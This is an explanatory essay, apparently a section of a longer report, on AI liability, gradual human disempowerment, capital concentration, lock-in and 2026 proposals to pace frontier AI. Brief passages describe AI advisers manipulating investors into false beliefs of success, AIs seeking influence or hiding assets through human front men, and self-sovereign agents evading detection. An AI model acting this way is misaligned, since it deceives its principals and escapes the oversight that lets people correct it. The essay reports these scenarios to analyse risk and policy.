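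The A-corp would also own the money and computing power its agents need, and could lose them in court if it caused harm. The authors expect this to influence even agents that don't care about the law, as long as their goals take resources to achieve. Agents in charge of an A-corp would also have reason to share the certificate only with agents whose goals matched their own. A-corps that were careless about this would lose their assets and disappear, and over time the survivors would behave like single, coherent actors that respond to legal penalties.

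That depends on courts working faster than A-corps can do damage, and on an A-corp having enough to lose. An A-corp with $1 million in assets loses no more by causing $50 million of harm than by causing $1 million. Owners could exploit this by splitting a risky business among many small A-corps, unless the law required minimum assets or insurance, or made the owners pay for any harm the A-corps couldn't cover.

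Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, like a corporation. That could help when agents carry out a plan together, but it is less useful when independent agents cause harm that none of them planned. The programs at the German petrol stations all had identifiable owners. So did the program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010, and CME Group called its orders "legitimate and consistent with market practices".

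## How could people lose influence without any AI seizing power?

Even if courts could trace every AI agent to a human owner, people could lose influence because the economy, the state and culture no longer needed them. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this danger. It describes a slow process that needs no sudden jump in what AI can do, whereas most writing about catastrophic AI concerns people who use it as a weapon or an AI that suddenly takes over. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, even if every machine worked as its owner intended.

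### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments, markets and media serve people fairly well, and they give two reasons for this. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without people, so anyone treated badly can withhold something the institutions need.

| People's role | What they can withhold | What could replace them |
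|---|---|---|
| Workers | Labour | AI and robots |
| Taxpayers | Part of the state's revenue | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | Obedience | Automated weapons and surveillance |
| Audiences and artists | Attention and new work | AI that produces and responds to media |

The next premise is that AI can take over all these roles. Institutions would then no longer need people to fill them, and so would lose one reason to serve people. This reason is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

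History offers some support for this concern. In Britain, real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites this period and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's argument that technology spreads prosperity only if it makes workers more productive and they can bargain for a share. British workers did eventually get a share, partly because factories could not run without them. People would not have that bargaining power if factories ran themselves.

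Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a company can profit from a game that keeps children awake. Some designers might refuse to make the game more addictive, but software instructed to maximise playing time would not.

Finally, a loss of influence in one area can cause losses in the others. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have reason to relax the rules on automation. The companies would then have more money for lobbying and advertising, and AI-made media could persuade voters that nothing was wrong. People normally use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for limits on what companies may do. That becomes harder if they are losing influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time.

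How much influence people lose depends on how strongly a loss in one area causes losses in others. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point lost in either the economy or politics leads to a loss of 0.6 points in the other. The losses shrink with every round, and people end up about 16 points down in the economy and 9 in politics. If each lost point led to a loss of more than one point in the other area, the process would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give no such numbers, and nobody has a good way to measure influence. Their argument therefore shows how people could lose all influence this way, but doesn't establish that they would.

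*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework depends on institutions serving people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. If they don't, policies designed to preserve the present arrangement would preserve one that is already failing.

### Related versions of the argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. As trial and error by machines outpaces human reasoning, companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police software might suppress complaints. Christiano expected no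 clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which gradual disempowerment does not require.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which humanity goes extinct without any single person or machine being the cause. In one of them, software takes over the management of companies, including the role of chief executive. Automated firms in materials, construction and energy trade mostly with one another because they make deals faster than firms run by people. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. As the web expands, it uses up or spoils things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.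 Critch argues that replacing any one firm would change little, because competition would push its successor to behave the same way.

Dan Hendrycks returned to the subject in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The paper describes an "erosion of control" in which people give up authority through many decisions that each save time or money. It argues that once AI sets the pace of business, managers need more AI to keep up, and that a government that removed AI from its army would be defenceless against its rivals. These three accounts explain why people would hand over control. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why institutions have looked after people so far, which lets us ask whether that reason will last.

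### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and power shrinks, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need, perhaps not even food and shelter.

Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment through the prices of scarce things. Suppose a household spends 5% of its income on energy, its income grows by 3% a year, and demand from data centres raises the price of energy by 10% a year. If the household keeps using the same amount, energy will take up its whole income after about 46 years, even though it earns nearly four times as much as before. Land is more worrying than energy because its supply is hard to increase, whereas higher energy prices would normally lead companies to build more power stations, as Hayek's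 account of markets predicts.

People could fare worse after losing relative power to AI systems than Europe's landowning aristocracy did after losing its dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Few people regret the aristocracy's decline, and many aristocrats' descendants live more comfortably than their ancestors did, so some would say that relative disempowerment alone is no catastrophe. But the people who gained power at the aristocrats' expense needed the same air, food and water, and made laws that protected everyone's supply. AI systems would not have those needs. Whether it would be bad for AI systems to gain power also depends on whether their interests count morally, which we cannot determine with an economic model.

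### Would owning capital protect people?

People might not need to work if they owned the machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines this possibility in a model where output depends on physical capital and on thinking, which either people or AI can supply. If people remain essential for some tasks, their work stays scarce and keeps a lasting share of income, but that share falls to zero if AI can do every essential task.

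The share that goes to AI software also falls to zero, perhaps after a temporary boom, because software is easy to copy. The hardware it runs on is then the scarce input, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in that hardware, or a basic income funded by taxing capital. People should not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

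Wealth is already very concentrated. On a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything, US incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth scores 0.75, and ownership of public stocks scores above 0.9. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives two reasons why such gaps widen. Rich people save more of their income, and large funds can hire better managers and earn higher returns. If two funds start at the same size, one that earns 7% a year will be about four times as large after 50 years as one that earns 4%.

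Even equal ownership among people would not protect them if AI systems became owners too. Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual" economy, in which AI systems control their own earnings. Managers might grant them this control to win market share, or the systems might take it. If the law did not let AI systems own property directly, they might hold it through human front men. People keep everything they own, but the AI economy grows faster, so the human share of all capital approaches zero.

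Suppose people own 99% of capital and AIs own the rest. People's capital grows by 3% a year because they live on much of what it earns, while the AIs' capital grows by 20% because they reinvest nearly everything. After 30 years, people own half of all capital, and after 60 years they own 1%. Nobody has stolen from them, and they are nearly six times as rich as when they started, but they have lost power relative to the AIs.

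The AI researcher Beren Millidge had reached a similar conclusion in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and control of the government, which should have let them buy the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. Millidge thinks people who own today's capital would fail for the same reasons:

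- Capital changed its form. Factories brought far higher returns than farmland, and AI may create kinds of capital that nobody can yet foresee.
- Owners could not invest in everything. Most growth went to new firms, many of which needed only a small loan to start and then expanded on their own profits.
- Landlords could take nearly all of a farmer's surplus as rent because they knew what a field would yield. They did not know what a factory would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.
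- Some of the new wealth always went to newcomers, and fast growth multiplied it.
- Managers know more about a company than its shareholders do and usually have more control over it. If AI ran the companies, this gap would be much wider.

Millidge illustrates the fourth reason with a leak of capital from people to AIs. If 1% of human-owned capital passes to AIs in each round of investment, people's share after n rounds is 0.99^n, which falls below half after 69 rounds. This assumes that no capital returns to people. If a government taxed 3% of the AIs' capital each round and gave it to people, the human share would settle at 75%, where the gains and losses balance. Capital can therefore protect people as long as they have a state able and willing to tax on their behalf.

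Millidge also sees little commercial reason to build AI that works for itself, since businesses would rather have AI that follows instructions. He expects independent AI to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from small increases in autonomy that each save money. He recommends rules that keep a person in charge. Arbel and colleagues, who propose letting AI systems run companies that people own, respond to the same worry by saying that the returns from automation have to flow somewhere. They think protection against most forms of disempowerment must be political.

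### Oil states, votes and law

Some governments already barely depend on their citizens' work. Political scientists call their countries rentier states because they live on the rent from a resource, usually oil. Irwin and colleagues give Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and argue that such governments have less incentive to look after their people. They expect the same of governments that live on taxes from AI.

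They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and α is 40%, the maximum is 37.5% of output. If α rises to 90%, it is only 9%. The state would have to find most of its money elsewhere, and it would lose little revenue if its citizens stopped working.

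Oil wealth has had different effects in different countries. Saudi Arabia has used it to give citizens public jobs and free health care without letting them elect a national government, which is roughly what relative disempowerment would look like. Norway was already a democracy with independent courts when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which Scott Alexander quotes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, predicts that the best case after AI is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". It also warns that a fixed ruling class would make gradual catastrophes more likely, since the powerful would have less reason to care about everyone else.

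Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needed people to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and most of them paid tax on their wages. Unlike oil, AI could replace those people. Researchers also dispute how far oil weakens democracy, so the comparison is more useful for illustrating the danger than for measuring it.

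Pensioners are a more hopeful precedent. They do little paid work and can't go on strike, yet democracies spend large sums on them, largely because they vote. A majority without jobs could also vote to tax machines and share out the proceeds. But pensioners have the sympathy of workers who expect to grow old, and of the officials and soldiers who uphold election results, who have parents themselves. A government that wants to ignore a vote today needs those officials and soldiers to obey. If police and ministries were automated, it might need only the cooperation of whoever controls the software.

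Competition between countries also limits what a vote can achieve. Owners can move capital abroad, so Growiec and colleagues think most of these policies would need international coordination. Christiano expected some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

The choice of tax also matters, because a government that taxes AI companies directly will want those companies to prosper, whatever happens to its citizens. Irwin and colleagues instead propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI services at the point of sale. (Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process.) Only final consumers would pay it, so the state would still gain when its citizens had money to spend. That incentive weakens if the citizens' money comes from the state. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass such taxes early, while they still depend on their citizens.

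### Would aligned AI help?

Researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably does what the people it serves want. Aligned AI ought to help people defend their interests. It could explain to each voter what a law would do, expose manipulation, and negotiate for people who can't afford a lawyer.

Christiano made a version of this point in response to Critch's production web. He argued that a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals, so it is unclear at what point the firm would start using its resources against the shareholders' interests. This is a good objection to any story in which automation is harmful by itself, because owners who can still collect the profits and spend them as they like have not lost control of the firm.

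Aligning AI with a firm's shareholders does nothing for people who own no shares. Shareholders can also want things that harm them collectively. Each may want their own firm to expand even if expansion by all firms ruins the farmland, and an honest AI would have to tell each of them that a firm holding back alone would only lose customers. For this reason, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully served its user.

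Better information does not always lead to action. Governments acted on scientists' warnings about the ozone layer. They have done much less about climate change because fossil fuels are part of almost everything people make and do, as AI probably will be.

Aligned AI could also help firms keep agreements to limit automation. Such agreements fail partly because no firm can see what the others are doing internally. An AI auditor that every firm trusted could check compliance and report only whether each firm had kept its promise, so their secrets would stay private. The firms would still have to give the auditor access, or a government would have to make them. AI can make cooperation easier, but people need enough political power to start it, which is a reason to negotiate these agreements early, while they have that power.

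People could also lose influence if they can't tell whether their AI advisers are aligned. Christiano imagined investors who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. These investors would have wealth, legal rights and apparently helpful AI, but no influence.

### Does an economy need human customers?

A common reply to these warnings is that companies need customers. If automation deprives people of income, sales fall, new machines become less profitable and firms stop buying them. This negative feedback would slow automation before people lost everything.

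Firms' need for customers limits automation less than it might seem, even if people are the only customers. In the layoff model, each firm keeps automating while its customers lose income, because most of the sales lost through its layoffs are its rivals' sales. The need for customers may matter more in politics. Supermarkets and car makers have reason to support wage subsidies or cash payments, because the recipients will spend the money on their products.

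Both effects disappear if machines and their owners can be the customers. According to Irwin and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, workers earn a much smaller share of income but people remain the main consumers. In the second, AI both produces and consumes. Irwin and colleagues plan only for the first, because they think the second occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

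The second stage is at least physically possible. A robot maker buys metal from a mine, the mine buys robots, and both buy electricity from a power company that buys metal and robots. Suppose households at first buy 70 of every 100 units an economy produces, and firms buy the other 30 to expand. If household purchases then fall by 3% a year while firms' purchases double every three years, after nine years households buy 53 units and firms buy 240. Growth figures would show that output had almost tripled, even though people consumed a quarter less and their choices as shoppers steered only 18% of production, down from 70%.

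Companies usually invest because they expect consumers to eventually buy something, so it is hard to explain why anyone would want an economy that produces mainly for itself. An owner who cares only about living well has no use for a mine whose metal is used only to build more mines. But owners can also want power or prestige, and a single billionaire can spend a fortune on rockets. Governments buy weapons because their rivals do. AI managers instructed to grow a firm would need no other reason to invest, and firms that reinvest everything will outgrow firms that pay dividends. Whether consumer demand limits investment therefore depends on what the people or machines controlling the money want.

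Two of the main warnings about automation are in tension, because a slump from lost demand can happen only if nobody replaces the spending of laid-off workers, while a self-sufficient machine economy requires that someone does. Both can't happen in full at the same time, so anyone who predicts both has to explain which comes first. The slump could come first, with shops and restaurants losing customers while data centres, power companies and arms makers keep growing, and end with an economy that sells less to households. In that case, lost demand would have slowed automation only in the industries that served people.

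### How far researchers disagree

The idea spread quickly after January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the paper that year, and by 2026 economists such as Growiec and colleagues were citing it in work on tax policy. In October 2026 CBS News presented the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which a researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". CBS News also said in the headline that it might be the hardest such scenario to stop.

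In an interview recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. The estimate also covers other risks, but he considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the danger. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he says he knows of no good proposed solution and thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long once disempowered.

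Others give very different figures for AI catastrophe in general. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". None of these figures separates a gradual loss of influence from a sudden takeover, so they are weak evidence of how likely experts think a gradual loss is.

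The more useful disagreements are about particular assumptions. One sceptic who replied to Kulveit and colleagues online expects people to keep owning capital, politicians to notice bad results and change course, and AI-made media to favour no particular side. He also doubts that societies will grant AI systems strong rights, because most people find the idea so unappealing. Without such rights, AI systems would find it harder to build up wealth. He accepts that these expectations could prove wrong, and thinks it is worth working to make them come true.

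## Could the path become irreversible?

Entrenchment could make it increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, for politicians to change course when they notice bad results. The economist Brian Arthur showed how such entrenchment can happen in a market even if everyone chooses sensibly.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two new technologies, A and B, that compete for the same users. The users arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half favour A and half favour B. Suppose a user gets a benefit of 10 from the favoured technology and 5 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier user who chose the same one. The extra benefit could come from repair shops, trained staff or improvements that experience makes possible.

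At first, everyone picks their favourite. But if A happens to get more than five users ahead, even people who favour B do better with A, because the larger crowd makes up for the 5 points they lose. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead grows with each arrival. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general condition. A's victory is certain once its lead exceeds

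(b − a)/s,

where b is what B's supporters get from B with no other users, a is what they get from A, and s is the benefit of each earlier user. In the example this is (10 − 5)/1, or 5.

Until one technology is six users ahead, the lead moves up or down by one at random, like the score in a coin-tossing game. If users pick the technology they naturally prefer when the two are otherwise equally attractive, this stage lasts only 36 users on average. A technology that leads by three already has a 75% chance of winning. Nobody could predict the winner from users' preferences, because equal numbers prefer each technology.

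The winner can also be the worse technology. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example from Arthur in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 users, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it.

Reversing course costs more with each person who adopts the leading technology. When A leads by six, a payment of just over 1 persuades a supporter of B to choose B. After another 100 people have chosen A, the payment must exceed 101. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology the market has shut out, while large ones may drive out the dominant technology instead. Governments that know which outcome they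 want should therefore act early.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can see such traps coming and coordinate to avoid them. The maker of B could sell it below cost until enough people used it. Governments can also coordinate a change that individuals couldn't safely make alone, as Sweden did one morning in 1967 when it moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies in which its rival was at most 2% to 6% more efficient. Puffert replies that foresight is poorest when a technology is new, so a market may settle before anyone knows which choice is better.

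Part of the dispute is about what "lock-in" means. A text published by FindLaw describes it as a situation where people know of a better alternative and could switch to it cheaply, but don't. By that standard, an economy that people disliked but could not afford to leave would not be locked in, even though it would be out of their control.

Automation has some of the features that Arthur's model requires. Early adopters produce data that make automation more attractive to later ones, as in the model of Farboodi and colleagues. But Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity level off. Some technologies become more expensive as they spread, like hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken. Shortages of electricity or chips could limit automation in the same way. Firms can also reverse a choice, as Zillow did when it stopped buying homes.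 And lock-in isn't always bad, since most people are happy that everyone drives on the same side of the road.

### Signs that the way back is closing

Four things would make an automated economy especially hard to reverse, and researchers could measure all of them.

| What makes it hard to go back | How to measure it | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Have staff do a day's work without AI and record how much they finish | Fewer people remain who could train others |
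| Dependence on machine-run supply | Switch off the software at one depot and time the return to manual work | Stocks would run out before manual work resumed |
| Concentrated wealth | Track the share of capital income that goes to the poorer 90% of households | That share falls while wages shrink as a part of all income |
| Captured politics | List the proposals on which AI companies and most voters disagree, and count who wins | The companies win more often, whoever holds office |

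Skills are easy to rebuild while enough people still have them. Suppose an industry needs 10,000 people who can work without AI, and each skilled person can train two more a year. If 2,000 remain, there will be 6,000 after one year and more than 10,000 within two. If only 100 remain, reaching 10,000 takes more than four years. If nobody remains, people have to work out the methods again from manuals and old records.

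A city can safely turn off the software that orders its food only if its shops' stocks would last until staff could restore manual ordering. If the shops hold three days of food and the switch takes two weeks, the city can't do so safely. It could if the shops held three weeks of food, or if staff practised often enough to make the switch in two days. Stocks and practice cost money every year, so a firm that competes on price has reason to cut both.

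Software that can cover its own running costs would be even harder to switch off. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Regulators could look for these by counting agents that no one claims to own, though the agents would have an incentive to avoid detection.

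Of the four, captured politics probably matters most, because a willing government can reverse the other three, at some cost, by paying for training, requiring firms to hold larger stocks and taxing wealth. Capture is also the hardest to measure. Companies that control the political agenda may keep proposals they dislike from reaching a vote, and a count of recorded decisions would miss those proposals.

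Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. This criterion helps identify which harms deserve attention, but it doesn't show how close an economy is to a point of no return. Repeating the same drills in restoring manual work every year would provide better evidence. If restoring it took two days last year and takes five this year, the path is becoming harder to reverse, even if nobody knows where the point of no return is.

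### Small harms and a final shock

An economy could also pass the point of no return unnoticed, because the damage is to its ability to recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanent decline. In the "decisive" route, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms gradually weaken society's resilience until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

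Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made people distrust what they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use household devices to commit crimes. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust each other or their governments enough to organise repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

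A simple calculation shows that the argument depends on whether people keep repairing damage quickly enough. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and can survive any shock smaller than the points it has left. New harms remove 5 points a year, and people repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 points, so a shock of 40 will never topple the society. If people repair only 5% a year and the yearly harm stays the same, the damage rises towards 100 points, and after 18 years a shock of 40 is enough to topple it.

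Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for repair to shrink as harms build up, because the harms make each other worse. For example, a government that has lost its citizens' trust will find it harder to regulate banks. Chin cites Charles Perrow's related theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even if every part seems to work as intended.

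Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest where it moves from collapse to permanent collapse. Past civilisations have fallen without humanity dying out. She answers that today's world is much more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that people can't recover from them. Countries also use their connections to send each other help, such as vaccines, loans and spare parts. Her scenario requires every region to fail at about the same time, which she describes in detail. It also requires the survivors to be unable to rebuild, but she says little about why they would be.

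She offers the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. She calls for simulations and for monitors to watch for early signs that society's defences are weakening. Without such work, nobody can tell whether a real economy is more like the society that repairs 10% of its damage or the one that repairs 5%.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both this account and Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment, in which institutions that no longer need people stop serving them. He argues that both accounts assume nearly uninterrupted technological progress and treat people as onlookers. He says they include only positive feedback and leave out the strikes, protests, laws and conflicts that could interrupt it.

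People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it has taken many. Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that is caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough and redirects the technology itself. Warning people about a harm from AI could therefore prevent it.

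Jedlička's precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent union action in the creative industries, where writers demanded rules on the use of AI. He points out that automation now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

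This last point is his strongest argument against permanence. If some countries automate more slowly, they keep skills and institutions that others could later copy, provided that the fastest country doesn't come to dominate the rest.

His claim about feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she says researchers need to learn when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss negative feedback between institutions, but they expect it to weaken.

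Resistance also may not work. The Luddites had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery, even though their employers still needed workers. A strike has less force when machines can do the strikers' jobs. Conflict could even be the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Jedlička concedes that a government that suppresses an uprising might make a society's path irreversible, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

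His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but a weaker reason to expect a safe outcome. Its main practical implication is that resistance could achieve much more while the economy still depends on people than the same resistance could 20 years later. In the calculation above, the question is whether people repair more or less as the damage grows.

### The brakes of 2026

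Three events in late 2026 might seem to show negative feedback. Share prices of AI companies fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, lost 5.5% on November 5, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

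A fall in share prices affects the pace of automation much more than its direction. Lower share prices can slow the construction of data centres, because companies raise less money from each share they sell. But they don't change how much a firm gains from replacing an employee with software that already exists, and a firm short of money may be keener to cut its wage bill. After technology shares crashed in 2000, people kept moving their work and shopping onto the internet.

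In late November, the Bank of England warned that AI companies' borrowing was adding to the risks in the financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud computing companies were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds during the year.

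A warning slows construction only if lenders respond to it, for example by charging higher interest. Debt can also make a path harder to leave. At an interest rate of 5%, $300 billion of bonds costs $15 billion a year, whether or not the data centres are running. A company with such debts loses more from a pause than one that paid for its buildings out of profits, and its lenders lose too if it can't pay. Both the company and its lenders would therefore have reason to lobby against a pause. Borrowing may speed up construction now and make it harder to reverse later, unless a crash comes first.

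Of the three, only the US elections in November could directly change the direction, because a legislature can bind all the companies in its country at once. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely, but that AI had decided few races. Any such law would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

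California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws requiring transparency, safety plans and incident reporting from the companies that build the most advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws help people see what the companies are doing, which they need to know before they can change course. But none of these requirements limits how much of the economy machines may run.

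### Keeping the option to stop

Several proposals from 2026 aim to make it possible to stop AI development later, without stopping it now. In June, Anthropic said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning development of the most capable systems (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

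Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement is a request to prepare and does not call for a slowdown now. That made it easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree with each other, so their agreement on building a way to slow down is little evidence of when they would use it.

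Governments still have good reason to start early on tools for checking that every country is keeping an agreement. Suppose the tools take two years to develop, and clear signs of danger appear only six months before the point of no return. Governments would then have to start 18 months before those signs appeared. If the danger never came, they would have wasted the money spent on the tools, which is small compared with the cost of an unnecessary pause.

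Like the firms in the layoff trap, an AI company falls behind its competitors if it holds back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called on the companies to agree among themselves on a common pace. However, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break competition law unless a government approves it.

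In November, Anthropic's chief executive put forward a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh calls this wait a "speed limit" and says that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself.

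A fixed 90-day wait for each model would limit development to about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes, so overseers would always have time for a review. If each model takes 180 days to build, the wait would cut the number of generations in three years from six to four. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the wait would cut the number from 36 to nine. But the wait wouldn't limit how much better each model is than the last, and it would only slow development unless the government also used its power to block a model.

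The main objection is regulatory capture, which happens when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had already predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. Major developers backed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. By December, however, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the proposals.

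The objection has some force. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $100 million. A slowdown also tends to preserve existing leads. But a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public. Whether this plan would lead to capture depends on things such as whether it exempts small developers, who pays the evaluators, and whether the government would block a model from a leading company. If captured politics is a main cause of irreversibility, a pacing law that gave a few companies more influence over their regulator could make the path harder to reverse.

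The White House has chosen voluntary commitments instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed in September. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Auditors can report problems, but they can't stop a company from leaving a voluntary agreement.

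All these proposals concern the companies that build AI, but most of the entrenchment would happen in the firms that use it. A country could halt the training of new models for a year and still lose its last experienced bookkeepers to software it already had. The tax on automated tasks would at least slow this. To be able to go back, the country would also have to pay some people to keep doing the work, even when machines were cheaper and nothing had gone wrong.
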